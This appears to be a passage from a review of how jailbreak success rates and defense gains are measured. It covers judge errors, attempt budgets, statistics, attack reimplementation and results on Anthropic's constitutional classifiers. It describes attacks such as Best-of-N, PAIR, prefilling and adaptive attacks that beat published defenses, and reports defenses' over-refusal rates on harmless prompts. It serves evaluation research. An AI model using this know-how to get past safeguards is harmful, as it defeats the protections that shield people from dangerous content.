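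The real share of missed jailbreaks may be higher than 23.6%. The researchers balanced 400 of the sampled answers between those the judge had labeled successful and those it had rejected. Missed jailbreaks are found among the rejected answers, and the sample contains too few of these if the judge rejects most answers in normal use.

### When judges do no better than a coin flip

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether judges stay accurate when the attack or the target model changes. They collected 6,642 human labels across 100 requests, four open-weight models and five attacks, one of which was just the direct request. They then compared four judges with the labels on a subset that had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pair of attack and model. On average, the judges were only slightly better than guessing. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of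 the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The "coin flip" applies only to answers that are hard to judge. Annotators labeled only answers that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. This saved a lot of reading but left out the plain refusals that judges handle well. Readers therefore can't use these accuracies to correct a published attack success rate, which covers every kind of answer. The results do show that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model.

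The paper's figures for how many of the labeled answers were harmful are also inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were less common. If so, only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

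False positives inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study. Each failed attempt is another chance for the judge to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

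Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

### A reversed ranking

A judge can also change which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an example in the appendix of the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply:

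| | Keyword rules | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 36% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model, was more vulnerable than Haiku when judged by keyword rules but much less vulnerable when judged by GPT-4. A paper on whether jailbreaks still work on newer Claude models could have reported either result, depending on which judge it used.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried four ways of arranging the request, and changing the judge reversed the ranking in only one of them. The ranking reversed again when they allowed ten attempts instead of one (32% and 44% by the keyword rules, 98% and 66% by GPT-4). All the rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 requests, so the gap under the keyword rules may be only eight requests.

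The appendix doesn't show which judge was right. The keyword rules may have rejected useful answers from Haiku for containing a refusal phrase, or GPT-4 may have been too generous. Both Claude models and the GPT-4 judge have since been retired, so nobody can rerun the comparison. People could still settle the question by reading the original answers, if a full set survives.

### When the judge is updated

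Most of the judges in the 30 attack papers that Fang and colleagues reproduced are gone or about to go, and switching to a successor can change the results substantially. *CoP* (2025), a paper on an automated attack, tried both GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the judge for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Score needed to count as a success | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.64% | 22.73% |
| 7 or more | 18.18% | 36.36% |

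Switching from the older judge with the strict cutoff to the newer judge with the loose cutoff multiplies the success rate by 2.7. The researchers chose the newer judge and looser cutoff because the results agreed better with the HarmBench classifier. This is a weak justification because that classifier also makes errors.

Evidence from other kinds of grading suggests that newer judges are not consistently more lenient or consistently stricter, so a standard adjustment may not correct for a change of judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders. Severity changed in all five pairs, with some newer versions stricter and others more lenient. An update can also make a judge worse. A measure of grading agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

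*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. On a set of code reviews, the same Mistral model could still tell good from bad. If a jailbreak judge failed this way, the measured attack success rate would be close to 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the cutoff the common score fell.

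Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small fixed set of items before using it, with about 200 queries in total. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting them is enough. If the order of the items has changed, the old items need new scores, because no adjustment can recover the order. If the judge no longer distinguishes between items, nobody should use it. Zhang and Yang tested research proposals, but nothing in the procedure is specific to proposals.

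### Keeping the old judge or adopting a better one

Using a frozen judge rules out judge updates as the cause of a change in attack success rate between, say, a 2024 model and a 2026 model. Even a mediocre judge will get the direction of that change right, provided that its error rates are the same for both models. Keyword rules are easy to freeze, and so are open-weight judges whose files the team has saved. A team can't freeze a hosted judge itself, because the provider controls whether it is changed or withdrawn.

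An unchanged judge can become less accurate because newer models fail in new ways. In Franco's tests, for example, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 43.9% of attempts. An empty reply contains no refusal phrase, so the 2023 keyword rules would count every one as a successful jailbreak. The model would wrongly appear to have a serious vulnerability.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) supports updating judges. Judges trained further on newer models' answers were much better than the old judges at evaluating such answers, and nearly as good on older ones. However, the paper covers fine-tuned judges in general, not jailbreaks in particular. It also covers deliberate retraining for the same task, which is quite different from a provider replacing one general-purpose model with another.

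The most accurate judge available is the right one for measuring how vulnerable a current model is, even if nobody has used it before. To measure change over time, the same judge has to score both models. An improved judge can do this as well as a frozen one if the old model's answers still exist. The frozen judge is needed only when the old experiment's success rate is all that remains.

### Overlap scoring

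A team that wants to change judges and keep its new results comparable with earlier ones can use overlap scoring, in which the old and new judges score the same stored answers. Because the answers are the same, any difference between the two resulting rates comes only from the judges, apart from any randomness in repeated verdicts.

Suppose both judges score 100 stored answers:

| | New judge accepts | New judge rejects |
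|---|---|---|
| Old judge accepts | 45 | 25 |
| Old judge rejects | 10 | 20 |

The old judge's rate is 70% and the new judge's is 55%. The two judges disagree in 35 cases, 25 in one direction and 10 in the other, which leaves a net difference of 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from old results would therefore give the right total here, but might be badly wrong for another attack.

Annotators can then read the 35 disputed answers instead of all 100. If they find that 5 of the 25 and 8 of the 10 are real successes, and the judges were right wherever they agreed, the true rate is 45 + 5 + 8, or 58%. The new judge's rate of 55% is then close, although the judge got 7 answers wrong. But the judges may make the same mistakes, as those in the study by Schwinn and colleagues did, so the annotators should also read a random sample of the other 65.

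The overlap should include answers from both the old and the new target, because the gap between the judges may differ by model, as it did in the earlier example of a fall from 80% to 20%. The team should report the gap for each model.

Between such changes, a small fixed set of answers with human labels would catch a silent update to the judge, which could otherwise look like a change in the target's safety. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitoring system that regularly sends such a set to a hosted judge. The answers and labels stay the same even when the target is updated, so if the judge's agreement with the labels shifts, the judge has changed.

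A team can run both judges side by side only while both are available, which for GPT-4o means until its shutdown in January 2027. After that, a team can still compare a new judge with the old one on the old answers if the original researchers saved each answer and the old judge's verdict on it.

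## Random variation, attempt budgets and reimplementation

An attack success rate can change even when a second team uses the same target model and judge. The model's answers vary from run to run, the second team may allow a different number of attempts, and its code may not do quite what the original code did. A reader who sees only the two percentages could mistake the resulting change for decay.

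### How far chance can move a rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a share p of n requests succeed, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for a success rate p is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a success rate of 60% on 50 requests, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the interval is roughly 46% to 74%.

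If two studies each draw their own 50 requests, both rates have sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 9.8 points here. Two studies of the same attack on the same model can therefore differ by up to 19 points without giving good evidence of a real difference. Narrowing the interval for a single rate to ±5 points would take about 370 requests.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. The Wilson interval, which remains valid at the extremes, runs from 0% to about 7%, so the attack may still work on as many as one request in 14.

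Chance also pushes published rates upward if researchers try several settings and report the best. Suppose a team tests nine settings on 50 requests each, and all nine have a true success rate of 60%. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 70% on average. A rerun of that setting should give about 60%, so the attack will seem to have lost ten percentage points.

Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported interval of ±10 points should be between ±17 and ±25 points.

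### Comparing two runs request by request

Part of the 19-point margin comes from the choice of requests, because some requests are harder than others. A team that reruns an attack on the original requests can remove much of this error by comparing the two runs request by request. Suppose the success rate falls from 60% to 44% on the same 50 requests:

| | New run succeeds | New run fails |
|---|---|---|
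| Old run succeeds | 21 | 9 |
| Old run fails | 1 | 19 |

The 16-point fall is within the 19-point margin for two separate samples. But the verdict changed on only ten requests, and nine of those changes were in the same direction. If only chance were at work, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The paired interval for the fall is about 4 to 28 points, which excludes zero. The second team needs the original verdict on every request to make this comparison, and if the paper reports only "60%", the team can use only the weaker test for separate samples.

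A team can get a more precise result by collecting several answers to each request and averaging the verdicts. In one of Miller's examples, the requests' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from randomness in the answers, and one third comes from the choice of requests. Collecting four answers per request halves the total variance, but no number of answers can reduce the part that comes from the choice of requests. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers as independent data. Ten answers to each of 50 requests are still a sample of 50 requests, and an error bar calculated as if there were 500 requests would be too narrow.

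Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much these methods help on a coding test of 164 questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The improvement may be different on jailbreak tests, since it depends on how much the answers vary and on whether the same requests are hard for both models.

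Refusals vary between repeated runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0. It estimates that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

### Success within k attempts

The number of attempts can move a rate much further than sampling error can. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

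P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred. If a paper allows a hundred attempts and a later team allows ten, the reported success rate drops by about 59 percentage points even though the attack works as well as before.

One might hope to correct for this by putting a paper's single-attempt rate into the formula. Unfortunately that doesn't work, because p differs between requests. Here are two lists of requests with the same single-attempt rate:

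| Attempts | Every request at 5% | One request in ten at 50%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

On the second list, the easy requests succeed within a few attempts and the others never do. Whenever requests differ in their chance of success, using the average p in the formula overstates the success rate for more than one attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a case in which the spread of p mattered more than its average. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models, under 49 different decoding settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to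 produce a success in 49 attempts. A team that changes the temperature may therefore see no effect with one attempt per request and a large effect with 49.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to extrapolate that allows for unequal requests. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each request. For large numbers of attempts, the success rate at N attempts then follows from the rate at a smaller number n:

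ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear. If 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then about 40% of the failures remain after 1,000 attempts, which raises the success rate to 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. The simpler method of putting each request's observed rate into the repeated-attempt formula was off by 12.04 points. It gives a zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 attempts, though some of these would succeed within 1,000. They caution that the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and request list, so a later team can't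 use α from another paper.

Both formulas assume that attempts on the same request are independent, which isn't true of adaptive attacks such as PAIR. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested three PAIR templates on the open model Mistral-7B. Their average success rate was 20% with one round and 59% with three, whereas three independent attempts at 20% would give at most 49%. Revising the prompts apparently helped more than extra attempts alone would have. By contrast, repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds little because the model usually gives the same answer.

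### When the budget decides which attack wins

Papers sometimes compare attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the decoding settings, reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation got 392 answers per request, while GCG got one. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

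Repeating a request can work nearly as well as using a jailbreak. In JailbreakRadar's tests, the best of 17 attacks reached an 88% success rate on Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same list of requests to that model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and reached 83%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and many of the requests were mild enough that the model answered them anyway, so the five-point gap doesn't precisely measure how much the best attack adds.

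Nguyen and colleagues did the same with 50 harsher requests, all of which Llama 2 had refused when asked once. They collected 100 answers to each request, and their rubric judge marked at least one answer as a success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues also showed that a change of budget can reverse a ranking. They compared DeepInception with a rewriting attack like Takemoto's on Vicuna, using the same 50 requests and the same rubric judge:

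| | Original budgets | Revised budgets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

The rewriting attack led by 32 points at first and trailed by 50 after the change. Both gaps are larger than the roughly 19 points that chance could produce between two separate samples of this size, though Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance. The revised version gives each attack at most five answers, which seems fairer, but it also cuts the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

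The repeated-attempt formula gives an 85% success rate after five answers if every request has a 32% chance per answer, but DeepInception's rate rose from 32% to only 66%. Differences in how likely each request is to succeed would explain the shortfall, but random variation could too, because the 32% was measured on only 50 requests.

Feng and colleagues found a second reversal, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. With one attempt each, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt, did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. By 15 attempts Best-of-N had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. Which attack is better depends on the number of attempts, so a paper that ranks them should report that number.

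Attacks given the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. In tests by Fang and colleagues, PAIR and GTA, which stages the request as a game-theory scenario, used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR. Those three also had competitive success rates.

### Requiring ten harmful verdicts

Requiring repeated success can also make the test harder to pass. In a May 2026 study, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of the chip company Qualcomm counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row. They tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

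Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so that it gave the same verdict every time. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the target's.

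Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo when the judge had to call an answer harmful ten times in a row. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this as an increase in the single-verdict rate. Requiring ten verdicts magnifies small inconsistencies, because a judge that calls an answer harmful with probability q each time does so ten times in a row with probability q¹⁰. A judge that flagged each of Crescendo's successful answers 91% of the time could produce the whole drop. With one verdict per answer, the same judge would lower the rate only from 86% to about 78%.

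Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are inflated, which is true if the inconsistent verdicts are mostly false alarms. But the ten-verdict rule also throws out a real success if the judge misses it once in ten tries, and they didn't compare the verdicts with human labels. A majority vote would treat the two kinds of error more evenly.

The test set was also very small. The main text gives the number of requests as ten, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated from 1,000. Ten is almost certainly right, since the requests came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. With ten requests, a 60% rate has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 30 points. Running each request with five random seeds narrowed that only partly. The small sample doesn't affect the direction of the main result, because requiring more verdicts can never raise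 a rate. The sizes, 12 to 24 points and 54 points, are rough estimates for these models and judges.

Monteuuis and colleagues also sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A team that uses a hosted model as its judge should therefore check how often the judge's verdicts change, even at temperature 0.

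### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

A second team often has to write the attack code itself, and a faulty copy can be mistaken for an attack that has decayed. To test this, Fang and colleagues had AI agents build each of five of their attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once from the text and the original code, which the agents could read but not run. The copies built from text alone had an average success rate of 66.5%, those built with the code averaged 86.3%, and the published rates averaged 77.0%.

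| Attack | Gain from having the code (points) |
|---|---|
| ABJ | 5.2 |
| EquaCode | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 34.8 |
| GTA | 48.6 |

(These gains average 20.8 points, not the 19.8 that the two means imply, so at least one of the figures is slightly off.)

Having the code mattered little for attacks that mostly fill in a template, but a great deal for those with many components. The code supplied details that the papers had left out, and rarely a new idea. These details included default settings, the order of steps, retry rules, and the exact format of prompts and outputs. GTA's published success rate is 100%, but the version rebuilt from the paper's text reached only about 51%. A team with only the paper could easily have concluded that the target had become much safer.

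Having the code probably makes less than a 20-point difference usually. Fang and colleagues chose these five attacks partly because they included the ones whose copies had most exceeded their published rates, which also helps explain why the copies built with code beat the published average. The difference was smaller across the full set of 30. The eight attacks with no available code averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, and the 22 with code averaged 2 points above. That comparison is also imperfect, since the attacks without code may have been simpler to rebuild.

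An attack's measured success rate also depends on which models are used to reimplement it. Fang and colleagues' system uses one language model to plan the work, a second to write the code and a third to check it. When they replaced only the planning model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% and ReNeLLM's from 72.4% to 54.0%, although the original code was available for both. The rate for PUZZLED, a simpler attack with no published code, rose from 79.2% to 82.0%. GTA reached 94% without the planning step, so using Kimi K2.5 as the planner lowered its success rate far more than omitting the plan did.

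## Why reported defense gains shrink or disappear

A defense's gain is the number of points it takes off the attack success rate (ASR):

gain = ASR without the defense − ASR with the defense

A defense's gain is the difference between the attack success rates with and without it, and both rates must come from the same model and the same attacks. A later team may find a smaller gain because new attacks get past the defense, which raises the success rate with the defense on. A newer model may also resist the attacks on its own, which lowers the success rate without the defense. The company that runs the defense may also have revised it, so that the published gain applies to an older version.

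### New attacks on the same defense

A defense's reported gain depends heavily on which attacks the paper used, even if none of them was designed to beat that defense. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defenses, including a standing instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests. On GPT-3.5, the reminder lowered the success rate of DSN, which appends an optimized string to the request, from 94% to 3%. It lowered the success rate of SeqBreak, which disguises the request, only from 100% to 98%. A paper would have reported a gain of 91 points for the same defense if it had tested only DSN, and 2 points if it had tested only SeqBreak.

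A defense's measured gain can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Luo and Han put examples of refusals in front of the reminder, one attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 83% to 51% on a single try. With 15 tries per request, the success rate was 100% with or without the defense.

Beyer and colleagues show that when a defense trains a model on prompts from one list, the model looks more robust on tests that use the same list or a similar one, because it has learned the list's patterns. Some of that gain disappears when someone tests the model on different requests.

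Reported defense gains shrink most when attackers study the defense first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, choosing and tuning the method for each. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The PIGuard filter held up better than the other filters, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time.

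These rates limit how much each defense could have helped, even without a matching test of the undefended model. The undefended success rate can't exceed 100%, so a defense that lets an attack succeed 96% of the time can have lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. PIGuard could have lowered it by up to 29 points.

Publishing a defense may make it less effective. MELON, another of the 12, relies partly on a hidden prompt that attackers aren't supposed to know. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the paper and the code.

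Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defenses against jailbreaks, so it would be wrong to cite the study as 12 broken jailbreak defenses. Attacks on those two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user often can't see.

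RPO, which adds an optimized string to the user's prompt, did badly even without an adaptive attack. Luo and Han ran five existing attacks against it on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and RPO lowered the attack success rate by an average of about two percentage points.

Reported defense gains also disappeared in earlier research on image classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. All 13 had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and their creators had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr and colleagues got past every one. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

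Tramèr and Carlini also worked on the 2025 study, which describes current practice as worse than it was a decade ago. Most papers on language-model defenses test them with reused, fixed prompts or with generic attack programs run on small budgets. The 2025 results also partly support the earlier view of automation. On a selected subset of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. A defense that withstands an automated adaptive attack may therefore still fail against human attackers.

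### The same defense on a newer model

A defense's gain can also shrink when the defense works exactly as well as before. Suppose it blocks 90% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without the defense | 60% | 5% |
| ASR with the defense | 6% | 0.5% |
| Gain | 54 points | 4.5 points |

The gain on the newer model is also much harder to establish. In a test of 100 requests, successful attacks on the older model would fall from about 60 to 6, which can't plausibly be chance. On the newer model they would fall from 5 to 0 or 1, which could be.

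In the best case for the defense, all five successes disappear and no new ones appear. In a request-by-request comparison, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff, so even this result on 100 requests isn't statistically significant.

Six changes in the same direction would be enough (about 3%), but a team would need around 200 requests to have a good chance of seeing six. Even 200 requests wouldn't show how good the defense is, because if it blocked 9 of 10 successes, the true share blocked could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Beyer and colleagues found that key results of a 2024 defense paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if tested only on public request lists.

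Baselines fall sharply in practice. Fang and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. A defense that blocked 90% of successful attacks would lower the rate by 67 percentage points on the first model and 27 on the second.

Luo and Han provide the closest thing to a real test. They chose combinations of defenses using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tried the same combinations on two newer models. One combination puts two filters in front of the model and two behind it. These are its results, averaged over five attacks:

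| Target | ASR without filters | ASR with filters | Gain | Average share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 5.3% | 90.6 points | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 3.8% | 72.7 points | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 0.3% | 27.8 points | 92.3% |

The filters blocked a similar share of attacks everywhere, but on GPT-5.4-mini the gain was less than a third of what it had been on the old models. (The request list also changed, from 100 requests to 200 mostly different ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

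Luo and Han chose Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because attacks succeed so often on them, which makes it easier to tell good defenses from bad ones. That choice is sensible, but it also means the original gain was close to the largest possible. They left out the most advanced commercial models, where attack success rates were near zero in pilot runs and a defense could reduce them only slightly.

The share blocked is a better figure to carry from one model to another than the gain in points, but it is unstable when successes are rare. On GPT-5.4-mini, DSN succeeded on 4 of 200 requests without the filters and 1 with them, so the filters blocked 75%. That 75% counts as much toward the average as another attack's drop from 148 successes to none. If DSN had failed on that one remaining request too, the average would have risen from 92.3% to 97.3%.

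When a defense's gain shrinks, its refusals of harmless prompts don't necessarily become less common. In one test, adding the four filters raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 8.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 0% to 7.2% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompts were designed to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

In a more extreme case, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compares 16 defenses on a test where the ASR is only 2.51% without any defense, so none could lower the ASR by more than about 2.5 points. Five reduced it to 0%, but they refused between 17.6% and 100% of harmless requests, up from 8% without a defense. Six others raised the ASR.

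### Few studies move a defense between models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that most defenses are designed and validated on a single model, and that nobody had systematically studied whether they transfer to other models. Their study covers 82 models from 24 providers. The defense they tested changes only the model's input. They optimized it on some of the models, applied it to others and measured the gain.

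Helm and colleagues found that borrowing a defense from the model whose answers to test questions were most similar to the target model's worked 4.1% better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider. So a defense tuned on a company's previous model may not be the best one for its next model. But the study compared many models and didn't isolate the effect of a version change.

Filters are probably the easiest defenses to move to a new model, because they work outside the model. Defenses that rely on the model's own behavior are less predictable. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) had the target model paraphrase each prompt before answering it. This lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B.

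Neither the increase on Mistral nor the 40-point gain on Llama is solid. The defense tests used only 20 prompts per model, so the increase on Mistral is the difference between 10 successes and 12. The judge looked for refusal phrases but recognized only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, such as "I can’t". In the main test, at least 49 of the 102 successes it counted on Llama 3.1 8B were refusals of this kind. Some of the gain on Llama may therefore come from refusals that the judge mistook for jailbreaks before the defense was added.

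*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on defenses that retrain the model. It applies six existing methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using the same training data for each method, and tests them on conversations that build up to a harmful request. X-Boundary was the best method on Llama, where it increased the average share of safe answers by 26 points, but ranked fourth on Qwen, with a 19-point increase. MUSE-D ranked first on Qwen, with a 40-point increase, but added only 7 points on Llama.

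Ma and colleagues also proposed a new method, and its best version beat all six on both models. The method stayed ahead under each of the six judges they used to score the answers, so the choice of judge doesn't explain its lead. However, on Qwen, the best version refused 26.4% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 7.2% for the original model.

Llama and Qwen come from different developers, so this isn't a version change either. But it suggests that a provider can't assume a training method's gain will carry over to new weights. The provider has to repeat the training anyway, and should repeat the test too.

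### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

A provider can also revise a defense while keeping its name. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models trained to block dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written set of rules describing what to block and what to allow.

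Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported on more than one version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the older design and compared it with several newer ones. These are the main results:

| Version | Test | Result | Refusals on Anthropic's own traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,700 hours of attempts by paid testers | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | About 44% |
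| 2025 improved version | Automated test with generated jailbreaks | ASR fell from 86% to under 5% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Older design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 695,000 queries by paid testers | 13 serious vulnerabilities | 0.073% |
| 2026 production version | 198,000 queries by paid testers | 1 serious vulnerability | 0.05% |

The 2025 prototype resisted thousands of hours of human jailbreak attempts, but it refused too many requests to be sold as a product. The improved version was practical, but the paid testers never attacked it. The human testing results and the 0.38-point increase in refusals therefore come from different systems, and neither system was shown to have both.

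Even the percentage-point gains within the 2025 paper aren't comparable. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the prototype lowered the ASR from 14% to 0.5%, a gain of 13.5 points. The improved version gained at least 81 points on different prompts, but both versions cut successful attacks by roughly 95%. The prototype's baseline was low because testers had often changed the question to get it past the classifiers. Even a model with no safety training met the success criterion on only about 16% of those prompts.

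We can't calculate a defense gain from the 2026 results, because Cunningham and colleagues had no matching test without classifiers. They measured the number of serious vulnerabilities per query, where a serious vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues' production version had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured when they rebuilt the older design. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of almost 90%. The reduction in computing overhead is much larger than a third, since the production version adds less than a twentieth of what the older design added.

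The production version had 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the rebuilt older design. This large apparent improvement is based on a single vulnerability in the production version. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance that the production version had one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both.

The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production version. In an earlier comparison between systems, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model makes little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with the scoring criteria. The higher reward and better information should have helped the attackers,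 making the production version look worse, while the new questions could have helped or hindered them. The production version is probably more robust, but the data don't show by how much.

Testers found four attacks that got answers to all the target questions from the rebuilt version of the older design, whereas nobody had managed this with the 2025 prototype. This does not necessarily mean that the design had decayed, because Anthropic had set the rebuilt version to refuse only about 0.1% of ordinary chats, which made it far more permissive than the prototype. Whether anyone finds such an attack also depends on who is looking. No paid tester found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question from an intermediate 2026 version, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

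Anthropic has continued to change its classifiers, including when it brought back Fable 5 in July 2026. A published result for "constitutional classifiers" therefore needs a version and a date, as a result for a model does.

### Whether a beaten defense still helps

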